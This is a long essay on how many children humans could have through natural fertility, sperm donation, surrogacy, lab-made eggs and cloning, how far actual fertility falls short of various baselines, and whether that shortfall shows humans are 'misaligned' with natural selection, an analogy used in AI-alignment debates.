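This concentration also spreads genetic defects. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a bull born in 1962, had about 16,000 daughters, and his genes make up around 14 per cent of the genome of American Holsteins. He carried a mutation that kills an embryo if it inherits a copy from each parent. Geneticists estimated in 2016 that the mutation had ended about 500,000 pregnancies worldwide. His long-run genetic contribution was still huge, because farmers valued the milk of his female descendants enough to keep breeding from his line.

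### Do few men want to donate?

Many sperm banks pay their donors, though one might expect men who wanted as many genetic children as possible to pay the banks instead. Several countries still do not have enough donors. About 85 per cent of the sperm that Belgian clinics use comes from abroad, as did about three-quarters of the donor sperm in Dutch clinics in 2024. The bioethicist Dorian Accoe, whose research The Brussels Times cites, notes that Belgian clinics do not actively recruit donors and that donors there are unpaid. These shortages therefore don't show that men refuse when asked.

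Few men apply, even where banks recruit widely. The Chinese bank with the height requirement, which advertised in newspapers and on social media, attracted 23,936 candidates between 2009 and 2019. That is about 2,200 a year in Henan, a province of nearly 100 million people.

*Feasibility of an altruistic sperm donation program in Canada* tries to estimate how many men would donate without pay. It starts with the 4,307,710 Canadian men aged 21 to 40 and assumes that 25 per cent of them would know that donors are needed, 15 per cent of those would be willing, 3 per cent would come forward for screening, and 1.3 per cent would pass. If each share applies to the men left by the previous step, the result is

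4,307,710 × 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.03 × 0.013 = 63 donors.

At the model's limit of 25 births each, the 63 donors would have 1,575 children. These shares are assumptions, so the model is weak evidence about what men want. But it shows how a country with about 160,000 willing men could end up with only 63 donors. Most never come forward, and screening removes nearly all the rest.

Even with low acceptance rates, applying to be a donor would be worthwhile for a man whose main aim was to spread his genes, so those rates alone don't explain why men don't apply. If an applicant has a 4 per cent chance of success and an accepted donor has four children on average, each application yields an average of 0.16 children. With an average of 20 children per accepted donor, it would yield 0.8. Applying takes some time and may reveal a health problem. Regular donation also requires going without ejaculation for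 a few days before each visit, which may be awkward for a man with a partner. This is still far less work than raising a child. A man whom every bank rejects can offer himself online, as Meijer and the Groningen donor did.

Donors rarely seem to donate in order to have descendants. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* summarises earlier research, which mostly found that men donated to help others, for money and out of curiosity about their sperm quality. But researchers relied largely on what donors told them, and a man who hoped for hundreds of children might not admit it to a sperm bank that limits how many families can use his sperm.

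A few men seem to want very many children. Meijer told a newspaper that he wanted to do something for others, but he also liked the idea of the children and parents forming one big family. According to the foundation's summons, he praises life in a tribe of blood relatives in his videos and describes today's small families as a serious problem. Durov has offered to pay for IVF for women who choose his sperm.

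Such men are rare, even though donation is now the easiest way for a man to have many children. The average number of children per donor would fall sharply if millions of men donated, but a man deciding whether to donate today competes only with the few who already do.

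## How far could surrogacy, laboratory-made eggs and cloning raise the limit?

A woman who wants hundreds of genetic children faces two limits that Jonathan Meijer didn't. Her ovaries usually release one egg a month, and each pregnancy takes nine months. Fertility clinics can now collect many eggs at once, and other women can carry the embryos.

In a 2022 comment on Nate Soares's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), Ben Pace suspected that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and that a few could have tens of thousands. He put the historical limit at about 50, or one birth every nine months throughout a woman's reproductive years. That would take 37.5 years with no time between pregnancies, so the modelled maximum of about fifteen is more realistic for most women. Pace imagined rich women paying poor women to spend over half their lives pregnant, and a world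 population 10 to 1,000 times its present size.

### How many children could one woman's eggs produce?

Hormone injections first make many of a woman's eggs mature together. A doctor then removes the eggs with a needle, and laboratory staff fertilise them. One retrieval yields about 5 to 100 eggs, though women over 42 often get 5 or fewer. Most eggs never become babies, because some do not fertilise, many embryos stop growing, and others fail to implant in the womb.

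Suppose that a 25-year-old gets 15 eggs from each retrieval and that one egg in 15 leads to a birth, which is roughly what clinics achieve with young women's eggs. Each retrieval is then worth one child. According to *The optimal age to freeze eggs is 19*, expected births per retrieval fall by 60 per cent between ages 25 and 37, so a retrieval at 37 would be worth 0.4 of a child. If the decline is steady, the average over those twelve years is 0.7. One retrieval every two months would give

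12 × 6 × 0.7 = 50 children.

A woman who got 30 eggs from each round, with one in ten leading to a birth, would have about 150 children. Pace's range of 50 to 100 is therefore biologically possible. But a typical woman would need 72 rounds of injections and surgery to have even 50. American guidelines suggest that egg donors stop after about six rounds, which would give her about six children.

Having tens of thousands of children would require eggs that clinics cannot yet use. A girl reaches puberty with roughly 300,000 immature eggs, and if one in 15 led to a birth, she could have 20,000 children. But doctors can retrieve only the few eggs that are close to maturity. Even if each retrieval led to three children, having 10,000 would take over 3,300 retrievals, or 278 years at one a month.

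Money is a tighter limit for most people. Surrogacy in the United States costs foreign parents up to $200,000 per child, according to *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025). At that price, 50 children would cost $10 million, not including the cost of raising them. Surrogates would also become scarce. If 1 per cent of the world's women had 50 children each this way, those children would account for half a birth per woman worldwide, or more than a fifth of all births.

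Egg donation is much less of a burden on the genetic mother, because the recipient carries and raises the baby. Thomas Kwa, another commenter on Soares's post, mentioned this option and suggested that women could also get male relatives to donate sperm. If a woman persuaded her brother to donate and he had 550 extra children, they would add as much to her inclusive fitness as 275 children of her own, because each would count half as much as her own child.

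### People who have had dozens of children through surrogates

The best-known recent case is Xu Bo, a Chinese billionaire who makes video games. In 2023, clerks at a Los Angeles family court noticed that he was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children. They found that he already had or was expecting at least eight more, all through surrogates. Long and colleagues report that he told the judge by video that he wanted about 20 American-born sons to take over his business. He had not yet met the children, and nannies were raising some of them in California. The judge refused his request, which left the legal status of the children he had paid for uncertain.

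His total number of children is uncertain. His company said on social media that he had more than 100 through American surrogates. *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the company later accused the Journal of fabricating information and said that only 12 had been born in the United States. The company also denied a former girlfriend's claim that he had 300 children around the world. Twelve is the only figure that both the court's research and the company support.

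Xu's surrogates may not have known how large a family they were helping to build. CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Patriot Conceptions, an agency involved, says he did not know either.

Other cases are smaller. A couple in Arcadia, California, had more than two dozen children, nearly all through surrogates within about four years, and became the subject of a federal human trafficking investigation. Wang Huiwu, an education executive, had ten daughters using egg donors, according to people close to his company. A Los Angeles lawyer told the Journal that he helped a billionaire have 20 children, and the owner of a Californian agency said he helped fill an order for 100, which the client had spread over several agencies. Another client wanted more than 200 at once, but the head of a chain of fertility clinics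 turned him away after asking how he planned to raise them.

These cases are poor tests of Pace's estimate for women, because a man can buy eggs from as many donors as he likes and so is not limited by the number one woman can produce. But they do show that a rich person can already obtain dozens of children within a few years. At $200,000 per child, Xu's fortune of $1.1 billion would pay for about 5,500 children, if he could find enough surrogates and the courts allowed it.

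### Eggs and sperm from body cells

Laboratory-made eggs would remove the limit on a woman's egg supply. Researchers usually start by turning skin or blood cells into stem cells that can become any type of cell in the body. They turn some of these into primordial germ cells, the forerunners of eggs and sperm, and grow them alongside the cells that would surround them in an ovary or testis. The germ cells must then go through meiosis, a division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and leaves one set in each egg or sperm.

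Researchers have done all this in mice. In 2016, Katsuhiko Hayashi's team made eggs from mouse skin cells, and the resulting pups lived normal lifespans and had healthy young. In 2023, Hayashi presented results on making an egg from a male mouse. *Фертильных мышей обоих полов получили с использованием только мужского генома* (Lishchuk, 2026) reports that researchers have produced fertile mice of both sexes using only a male genome, after removing the Y chromosome with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

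Making eggs in the laboratory is still very inefficient. Only about 1 to 3 per cent of laboratory-made mouse eggs can produce viable pups, according to Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*. Landecker and Clark (2026), in *Considerations for the future of in vitro gametogenesis in fertility care*, report that researchers transferred hundreds of embryos into female mice and got very few births. Landecker and Clark attribute this to errors in meiosis, failed fertilisation and incomplete resetting of the chemical marks that control which genes are active.

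Human eggs are further behind. In June 2026 the company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had made early eggs (primary oocytes) from blood cells. It grew them in thousands of "mini-ovaries", small balls of tissue in which the cells began meiosis and formed follicles, the structures that hold eggs in the ovary. These eggs are still too immature to fertilise. The company still has to grow them to full size, get them through the rest of meiosis and show that they can produce healthy embryos.

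Work on human sperm has reached a similar stage. Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) describes how a team at the University of Pennsylvania turned skin or blood cells into early sperm cells. The researchers combined the human cells with cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the mixture into mice. Some of the human cells began meiosis but none matured, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*.

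The Utah company Paterna Biosciences says it has grown complete human sperm, but The Hustle's *New level of ‘test tube baby’ unlocked* notes that nobody has independently verified this. Hayashi has estimated that his team is about seven years from producing viable human sperm, according to PET's *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab*. Laboratory-made sperm would not increase the number of children most men could have, since they already produce far more sperm than they could use.

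A quicker method uses a donor's egg. Scientists remove the egg's chromosomes, put in the nucleus of another person's body cell, and make the egg discard half of that person's chromosomes. They then fertilise it with sperm. Landecker and Clark report that this takes less than a day and that about 8 per cent of the fertilised human eggs grew long enough to be ready for the womb. But every embryo had the wrong number of chromosomes. Each attempt also uses up a donor's egg, so the method would not increase the total number of eggs, though it would let a rich woman replace other women's genes with her own.

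If researchers solve these problems, a woman could have as many eggs as she wanted from one blood sample. Reaching Pace's figure of tens of thousands of children would then depend on money and on how many women were willing to carry them. At $200,000 per child, 10,000 children would cost $2 billion.

### Cloning

Cloning requires only one genetic parent. In nuclear transfer, the technique that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, a scientist removes the nucleus of an egg and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be cloned. A chemical or electrical stimulus starts the egg dividing, and a surrogate mother carries the embryo.

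Few cloned embryos survive. Tomma (2026), in *This is what happened when a scientist made a clone*, reports that Teruhiko Wakayama's team in Japan began with a success rate of about 7 births per 100 embryos transferred in mice. In pigs, *Ovulation Statuses of Surrogate Gilts* reports 26 live piglets from 2,475 embryos in one group, or about 1 per cent. Global Times' *China clones calves from 16-year-old Bull* (2026) reports that 50 cloned embryos were transferred to 40 cows. Ten cows became pregnant, and six of them lost their pregnancies. By the end of August 2026, two calves had been born and two cows were still pregnant, giving a success rate of between 4 and 8 per cent.

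Monkeys have been especially difficult to clone. *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models* records two cloned macaques in 2018 and five more in 2019. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024) describes how another team cloned a rhesus monkey. They put the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which form the body, inside the outer layer of an ordinary embryo, which forms much of the placenta. The result suggests that faulty placentas are one reason clones die before birth.

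Wakayama's team also made clones of clones for 20 years, starting from one female mouse in 2005. By 2013 the team had produced 581 clones over 25 rounds (RIKEN, 2013). The success rate rose to 15.5 per cent in the 26th generation but fell to 0.6 per cent in the 57th and 58th. The last clones died soon after birth. In all, more than 30,000 attempts produced about 1,200 mice.

The cause was a build-up of mutations, which appeared about three times as fast as in ordinary mice. A clone inherits every mutation in the cell it came from, but sexual reproduction gives some offspring fewer harmful mutations than their parents, and selection can favour those offspring. Nature Asia's *Limitations of repeated cloning in mice* (2026) reports that when late-generation clones mated naturally, their grand-offspring were more fertile and had normal placentas.

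This limit would hardly matter to someone who wanted many clones, because a laboratory could make all of them from the original person's own cells. Even if each clone were copied in turn at age 30, reaching 25 generations would take about 750 years. The failure rate in the first generation matters much more. If only 4 to 8 per cent of embryos led to a birth, each birth would require about 12 to 25 embryos, and many surrogates would have miscarriages.

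No birth of a human clone has been confirmed. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights and British law both prohibit reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal law specifically against it, but Landecker and Clark say that Michigan, Missouri and nine other states ban nuclear transfer completely, even for research.

A clone counts as two children in gene copies because it carries all of a person's nuclear genes rather than half. But the small amount of DNA in mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, comes mostly from the egg. The cloned Przewalski's horses in *Endangered Przewalski’s Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells*, for example, have mitochondrial DNA that does not match the original animal's, because the eggs came from domestic horses.

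A child made from one person's sperm and the same person's laboratory-made egg would also count as two, since all its nuclear genes would come from that person. But this would be extreme inbreeding. For each gene of which the parent had one harmful and one healthy version, the child would have a one in four chance of inheriting two harmful versions. A clone would have one of each, like the person who was cloned.

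### Every pregnancy still needs a womb

None of these techniques reduces the number of pregnancies needed for a given number of babies. In a population of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, if each woman carries 15 babies over her lifetime, close to the modelled maximum, 15,000 babies are born, whoever the genetic parents are. If ten rich women have 1,000 genetic children each through surrogates, the other 990 women can have only 5,000 between them, or about five each, and the average across all 1,000 women is still 15.

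Cloning does not raise the average either, even though each clone counts as two children. The table gives the average for each sex in the same population, with clones counted this way.

| How people reproduce | Average woman | Average man | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every baby has a mother and a father | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Every baby is a clone of a woman | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Half the babies are clones of women and half of men | 15 | 15 | 15 |

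In the second row, each woman carries 15 clones of herself, which doubles her genetic contribution, but men contribute nothing. In the third row, women and men have 7.5 clones each, which is genetically equivalent to 15 children each. A baby has only one full set of nuclear genes, so a parent who supplies all of it replaces the half that the other parent would have supplied.

The average woman could have more than 15 births if she conceived faster than usual. The model allows 20 months between births, including 7.5 months waiting to conceive. If IVF with young eggs cut this wait to 2.5 months, the interval would be 15 months and the average woman could have about 20 births in the same 25.5 years. Young eggs would also let women carry pregnancies later in life, and five extra years would raise the total to about 24. Transferring two embryos at a time would produce more twins, though twins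 are somewhat less likely to survive than single babies.

Unreliable embryos would have the opposite effect. Suppose nine transfers in ten fail and each failure takes up two months of a surrogate's time. She would lose 18 months for every birth, on top of nine months of pregnancy and 1.5 months of recovery. That makes an interval of 28.5 months, which leaves time for only about 11 births. Laboratory-made eggs and cloning could therefore lower the average until they become much more reliable, even while helping a few rich people have enormous families.

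Pace's population growth would not need surrogacy. At 15 births per woman, each woman would have about 7.3 daughters. If nearly all survived and generations lasted 30 years, the population would grow a thousandfold in about a century, given enough food and space. If surrogates carried rich women's embryos instead of their own, the population would grow no faster.

Artificial wombs could remove the limit, but one that could support only the early part of pregnancy would be of little use. Asterisk's *Artificial wombs when* explains that an IVF embryo has to enter the womb at about the stage when it would normally implant. An embryo grown much past that stage in a laboratory can no longer implant, so the laboratory would have to support it until birth.

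Machines for very premature babies are a more practical goal, because they could take over partway through a pregnancy. If doctors could safely move every fetus to a machine halfway through, the interval between births would fall from 20 months to 15.5, and the average woman could have about 20 births instead of 15. The number of babies would still depend on the number of women unless a machine replaced the whole pregnancy.

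## How large is the shortfall under each baseline?

Possible baselines range from two children per woman to more than a thousand for one man. Some count births and others count children who grow up, so measuring the shortfall under each baseline requires both figures for actual reproduction.

The latest world figure for births is the UN's projection of 2.23 per woman for 2026, reported in StatisticsTimes' *Countries by fertility rate* (2026). In *The role of mortality in fertility transition studies*, Skirbekk and Spoorenberg (2025) calculate survivors by multiplying births by the chance of living to the average age of childbearing. This gives 2.13 surviving children per woman for the world in 2023, in the same unit as the forager figures.

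A negative shortfall in the table means that people today exceed the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline value | Actual value | Unit | Shortfall | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 57 traditional societies | 6.1 | 2.23 | births per woman | 63% | 2.7 |
| Hutterites, married from 20 | 10.9 | 2.23 | births per woman | 80% | 4.9 |
| Hutterites, married from 15 | 12.4 | 2.23 | births per woman | 82% | 5.6 |
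| Total fecundity rate | 15.3 | 2.23 | births per woman | 85% | 6.9 |
| IVF with young eggs and five extra fertile years | 24 | 2.23 | births per woman | 91% | 11 |
| Foragers, long-run average | 2.0 | 2.13 | surviving children per woman | −6.5% | 0.94 |
| Hadza | 3.0 | 2.13 | surviving children per woman | 29% | 1.4 |
| Ache | 4.3 | 2.13 | surviving children per woman | 50% | 2.0 |
| Fifteen births where nearly every child survives | 14.3 | 2.13 | surviving children per woman | 85% | 6.7 |
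| Egg retrieval and surrogates | 50 | 2.23 | births to one woman | 96% | 22 |
| Fath-Ali Shah | 260 | 2.23 | births to one man | 99.1% | 117 |
| Jonathan Meijer, sperm donor | 550 | 2.23 | births to one man | 99.6% | 247 |
| Moulay Ismael, usual figure | 888 | 2.23 | births to one man | 99.7% | 398 |
| Moulay Ismael, highest estimate | 1,171 | 2.23 | births to one man | 99.8% | 525 |
| Average great ape species | 140,000 | 8.3 billion | individuals alive | −5.9 million % | 0.000017 |

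Against the Hutterite baseline, the shortfall is 1 − 2.23/10.9 = 0.80, and the factor is 10.9/2.23 = 4.9. Against the total fecundity rate, the shortfall is 1 − 2.23/15.3 = 0.85. Against the usual figure for Moulay Ismael, the factor is 888/2.23, or about 400.

A small error in the world's birth rate would hardly affect these figures, but it could move the world from above foragers' long-run average to below it. According to bne IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity has probably fallen below replacement, and they put the world's replacement level nearer 2.20 births than the usual 2.1 because more children die in poor countries. The UN's figure of 2.23 is 1 per cent above that level, while a rate of 2.1 would be 5 per cent below it. The surplus in the table is larger than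 1 per cent partly because the table rounds the number of survivors needed for a steady population down to two, when slightly more are needed because more boys than girls are born.

The shortfall also depends on the age at which a child counts as a survivor. In a steady forager population, a woman who lived through her fertile years had about 2.6 children who reached 15, but only about two who reached 30. Today hardly anyone dies between those ages, and the number of children who reach 15 must lie between 2.13 and 2.23 per woman. People today therefore fall 14 to 18 per cent short of foragers if survivors are counted at 15, but slightly exceed them if survivors are counted at 30.

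### Mixing births with surviving children

In 1950 the world's women had 4.85 births each on average, while Ache women raised 4.3 children to adulthood. Dividing one by the other suggests that women in 1950 exceeded the Ache by 13 per cent. But many of the babies born around 1950 died young, and Skirbekk and Spoorenberg put the number of survivors at 3.36 per woman. The corrected shortfall is

1 − 3.36/4.3 = 0.22,

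so women in 1950 fell 22 per cent short of the Ache. One could also correct the comparison by using births on both sides. Ache women who lived through their fertile years had 8.2, which gives a shortfall of 41 per cent. Both corrected figures are legitimate, and they differ because a smaller share of Ache children survived.

Trends can also depend on whether one counts births or surviving children. Births per woman in Mozambique fell from 6.00 in 1950 to a projected 4.54 in 2026, so the shortfall against the total fecundity rate rose from 61 to 70 per cent. Yet Skirbekk and Spoorenberg list Mozambique among seven countries where the number of surviving children had not begun a clear decline by 2023, because better survival had offset the fall in births. For 165 countries between 1950 and 2019, Malani and Jacob estimate that a third of the fall in births made no difference to how many children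 survived to working age, according to Our World in Data's *Fertility rate accounting for survival until childbearing age* (2025).

The Hutterite figures are for married women, whereas 2.23 is an average for all women. The 80 per cent shortfall therefore includes births that women forgo by marrying late or not at all.

The Amish shortfall depends on which women are counted. *Amish fertility in the United States* estimates just over six births per woman for all Amish women, about 52 per cent short of the Hutterites' 12.4, but 8.4 for married women who speak Pennsylvania Dutch (32 per cent short). A sample from Amish directories gives 7.1 for married women (43 per cent short). Among Americans generally, married women had a rate of 4.1 (67 per cent short), while the UN projects 1.63 for all American women in 2026 (87 per cent short).

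### One man's record and the average man

The factor of 400 compares one extraordinarily lucky man with an average. Men can't average more children than women when there are equal numbers of each, so both fall 85 per cent short of 15.3 children.

A single man today could have more children than that, but the record is a poor guide to how many he could expect. The average donor at British clinics has about four children through donation, 1.8 times the world average, while Meijer has 247 times the average.

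Moulay Ismael's lead is also smaller when compared with people who lived without modern birth control. If men in his time averaged 6.1 children, as in traditional societies, his 888 children are 146 times the average. Most figures for prolific men also include children who died young. Fath-Ali Shah's 260 children are 117 times the present average, but probably only a little over 100 of them grew up. Dividing 100 by 2.13 gives a factor of 47, less than half the factor based on births.

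### Countries and religious groups today

South Korea's 0.8 births per woman and Chad's projected 5.84 are near the two ends of the range for countries. Only 13 per cent of countries and areas had rates of 4.0 or higher in 2024, according to the United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025), down from about 40 per cent in 1994.

Women in some religious minorities in rich countries have more children than women in Chad. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives 6.5 births per woman for Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews in 2021–2023, down from 7.5 in 2003–2005. Other Jewish women in Israel had 2.2. The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs estimates a lower rate for the ultra-Orthodox, 6.1, which is a 43-year low according to Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*.

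Each cell below gives the shortfall, with the factor in brackets.

| Population | Births per woman | Against traditional societies (6.1 births) | Against Hutterites (10.9 births) | Against total fecundity (15.3 births) | Against foragers' long-run average (2 survivors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.80 | 87% (7.6) | 93% (14) | 95% (19) | 60% (2.5) |
| World | 2.23 | 63% (2.7) | 80% (4.9) | 85% (6.9) | −6.5% (0.94) |
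| Chad | 5.84 | 4% (1.04) | 46% (1.9) | 62% (2.6) | −102% (0.49) |
| Amish | about 6 | 2% (1.02) | 45% (1.8) | 61% (2.6) | −200% (0.33) |
| Ultra-Orthodox in Israel | 6.5 | −7% (0.94) | 40% (1.7) | 58% (2.4) | −225% (0.31) |

The last column is based on a child survival rate of 100 per cent for South Korea and the two religious groups, which is nearly correct, and 69 per cent for Chad, the world average in 1950. Chad's real rate is probably higher, so its surplus over foragers is probably larger than shown.

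Chadian, Amish and ultra-Orthodox women have about as many births as women in traditional societies. If the ultra-Orthodox average is 6.1 births per woman, their small surplus over those societies disappears. The Amish and ultra-Orthodox raise far more children than foragers did because so few of their children die. The ultra-Orthodox population grew from 750,000 in 2009 to about 1.45 million in 2025, even though its women fall 58 per cent short of total fecundity.

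National averages have been well below the Hutterite figure since at least 1950. The highest that year was Rwanda's 8.15, which is 25 per cent below the Hutterites' 10.9 and 47 per cent below total fecundity.

South Korea's figure may overstate how far its women will fall short over their lives, because some may only be postponing children. The average age of mothers giving birth there reached 33.8 in 2025, according to The Korea Times. If South Korean women eventually average 1.2 births instead of 0.8, their shortfall against total fecundity will be 92 per cent instead of 95. The ratio of total fecundity to births would change more, from 19 to 13.

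### Percentages and logarithms

The largest baselines give similar percentage shortfalls because each doubling of the baseline halves the remaining distance to 100 per cent. The Hutterite baseline is 1.8 times as high as that of traditional societies, and using it instead adds 16 percentage points to the world's shortfall. Replacing total fecundity with Moulay Ismael's 888 children raises the baseline 58-fold but adds only 14 points.

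Taking logarithms spreads these baselines out, because multiplying the factor by a given amount always adds the same distance. In base-10 logarithms, the world's factor is 0.44 against traditional societies, 0.69 against the Hutterites, 0.84 against total fecundity and 2.60 against the sultan's 888 children. The step from traditional societies to the Hutterites is now 0.25, and the step from total fecundity to the sultan is 1.76.

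Percentages can also hide differences between populations. Ultra-Orthodox women have about eight times as many births as South Korean women, but against a baseline of 888 children their shortfalls are 99.3 and 99.9 per cent. On the logarithmic scale, the two groups are 0.91 apart whatever the baseline.

A further problem is that a shortfall cannot exceed 100 per cent, while a surplus has no limit. If the baseline is twice the actual figure, the shortfall is 50 per cent, but if the actual figure is twice the baseline, the shortfall is −100 per cent. The base-10 logarithms of the baseline divided by the actual figure are 0.30 and −0.30. This lack of a limit is why the comparison with apes gives the absurd shortfall of −5.9 million per cent, for which the logarithm is −4.8.

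Percentages are better for measuring the shortfall in number of children. Against a baseline of 15.3, each extra birth reduces the shortfall by 6.5 percentage points, whether it is a woman's second or her tenth. For growth over many generations, logarithms are better because each generation multiplies the one before. If one family line leaves twice as many survivors per parent as another in every generation, it has eight times as many descendants after three generations.

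The choice of scale can't reverse the order of the baselines for a given population or turn a shortfall into a surplus, but it can change which of two gaps looks larger, as with the Hutterites and the sultan. It can also reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose half the women in one population have 0.8 births and half have 6.5, while all women in another have 3. The mixed population averages 3.65 births, so its shortfall against 6.1 is 40 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the uniform one. But averaging the logarithms of each group's factor puts the mixed population further from the baseline, at 0.43 compared with 0.31.

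On either scale, the world falls well short of every baseline for births, even the 6.1 of traditional societies. South Korea also falls short of every baseline for surviving children, including foragers' long-run average of two. The ultra-Orthodox raise about 50 per cent more children than the Ache, who raised more than any of the other four foraging groups, but they have 40 per cent fewer births than the Hutterites, who had 10.9.

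## Which baseline would show that humans are misaligned with natural selection?

Misalignment is about aims, so a shortfall in births matters here only as evidence about what people want. The best-known arguments make little use of Hutterites or foragers as baselines. Some writers compare people with an imagined being that cares only about spreading its genes, while others compare humanity with other apes or with an extinct species. These two kinds of comparison give opposite answers about whether humans are misaligned with natural selection.

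### The baseline behind each argument

Nate Soares (So8res) argued in 2022 that people regularly sacrifice fitness for other things they value. He imagined an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that would guide them more efficiently to safe places with plenty of food. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. They would also let someone kill them and use their atoms to spread their genes as widely as possible. Soares would refuse the first offer and expects his readers to find the second abhorrent. His baseline is the choice a perfect fitness maximiser would make, so the argument applies even to someone with ten children.

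Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier described such maximisers in *Thou Art Godshatter*. They would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets that harmed their chances of surviving or having children. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, but would kill themselves once they became too ill to be worth feeding. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky's later book with Soares argues that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. One of the book's main analogies is that selection favoured fitness, but people ended up loving ice cream and using condoms.

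In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre compares what people achieve with what they could achieve if they tried, and gives four reasons to think that they aren't trying. Few men are keen to donate sperm, and many couples who could raise children deliberately avoid pregnancy. TekhneMakre also feels revulsion at a humanity made up of copies of one person, and hopes that people will one day stop depending on DNA altogether. The first two reasons are about what people do, while the last two are about what they say they want.

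Jacob Cannell's baselines are much lower. Besides comparing humans with other apes, he asks in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* whether intelligence has ever made a species stop reproducing and die out. A species fails that test only if it is extinct, so humans would pass until the last person died, even if women averaged half a child each.

Quintin Pope doesn't think the gap needs a special explanation. In a comment on Soares's post, he pointed out that selection acts on genes, which affect how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, whereas people form their values during their lives. Nobody in prehistory had the concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour brains that came to value it. Pope compared shaping values through genes to steering a plane to a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at take-off.

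Another commenter, James Payor, replied that our ancestors did have some sense of how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was. Pope agreed that they had related ideas, and thought people were more likely to value those than fitness itself. This weakens Pope's explanation somewhat, because people can want as many grandchildren as possible without knowing any genetics, and that desire would track fitness far better than hunger or lust does. If lacking the concept of fitness were the whole explanation, we might expect most people to plan for very large families.

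Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) compares humans at two points in time. Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each person to have about as much inclusive fitness as possible, given how everyone else behaved. She gave them drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar, tested them in Africa, and came back in 2025. Byrnes supposes that people were close to their individual maximum at first. He argues that they clearly aren't now, because if they were, they would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

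Byrnes assumes the starting point without showing it, but it is plausible. A forager woman who was short of food may not have been able to conceive any sooner, so foragers may not have been able to have more children, even though large families seem to have done them little harm.

One could also compare people with the particular drives that selection gave them. Byrnes attributes this approach to Kaj Sotala, who emphasises that people still like sweet food, sex and eating when hungry. By that standard, humans show little misalignment. But the comparison leaves out that the same drives now have very different results, which is why the human case interests AI researchers.

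### What "could" means

TekhneMakre's argument depends on what people could have done. Let *A* be the set of courses of action open to a person, *W*(*a*) the fitness they could expect from course *a*, and *a*<sub>0</sub> the course they actually take. The unused opportunity is

gap = max *W*(*a*) − *W*(*a*<sub>0</sub>),

where the maximum is over every *a* in *A*. Dividing the gap by that maximum gives the shortfall. Removing options from *A* can make the gap smaller but never larger, as long as the person's actual course stays in the set.

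The example is a hypothetical married woman of 25 who has an ordinary income in a rich country and will have two children. The table adds one limit at a time. It uses the earlier estimates for egg retrieval and egg donation, and it uses the Hutterite birth rates from age 25 onwards, which add up to 8.2 births.

| Limit added | Best remaining option | Expected children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present medicine | Egg retrievals until 37, with surrogates | 50 | 48 |
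| Her income | Births at Hutterite rates and six rounds of egg donation | 14 | 12 |
| Clinics' choice of donors | The same, with a 2.5 per cent chance that a clinic accepts her eggs | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Her husband's consent | Four births and no donation | 4 | 2 |
| What she can bring herself to do | Two births | 2 | 0 |

The gap falls from 48 children to none across the rows, even though the woman and her behaviour stay the same. The law could also change the result. A ban on surrogacy would remove the first option even if she won the lottery. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* thought that a man who donates sperm privately might have to pay child support. If so, private donation could financially ruin some men while costing others nothing.

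*W*(*a*) should be what a person could reasonably expect at the time, because people are limited by what they know as well as by what they can physically do. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe is physically able to dial it, but their failure to open the safe doesn't show that they don't want the money. Likewise, marrying a man who turns out to be infertile doesn't show that a woman didn't want children.

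The last row of the table is the most problematic. Shoshannah Tekofsky, who disagreed with Soares, argued that some people do maximise their fitness with "the hand that we have been dealt", which includes their emotions and intelligence. Tekofsky would still call someone an optimiser if they recognised the best course but were too frightened to take it, because fear limits their options.

She is right about some cases, such as a woman who badly wants another child but is too afraid of childbirth to have one. But if every kind of unwillingness counts as a limit, nobody can fall short of their maximum. A man who dislikes children and avoids having any would count as a perfect fitness maximiser, because he can't bring himself to have them.

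TekhneMakre's test avoids this problem. The test is whether somebody would obviously have had more children if they had been trying to, with the same money, health, knowledge and circumstances. Fear still counts as a limit if it would have stopped them even then. One can often tell whether it would have, because people who want something but fear the usual way to get it tend to look for treatment or another way. The frightened woman might consider a surrogate or adoption, or ask a doctor about a planned caesarean, whereas the man who dislikes children would do none of this.

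Cannell points out a related limit, which is that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and so cannot work out the effect of every action on its genes. He thinks that a mass of indirect drives is the best design for a brain with so little power, and that a mind which explicitly calculated its fitness would have done badly. This may well explain why people overlook complicated ways of having more descendants, but not why they turn down simple ones they know about, since it takes very little thought to understand that donated sperm leads to children.

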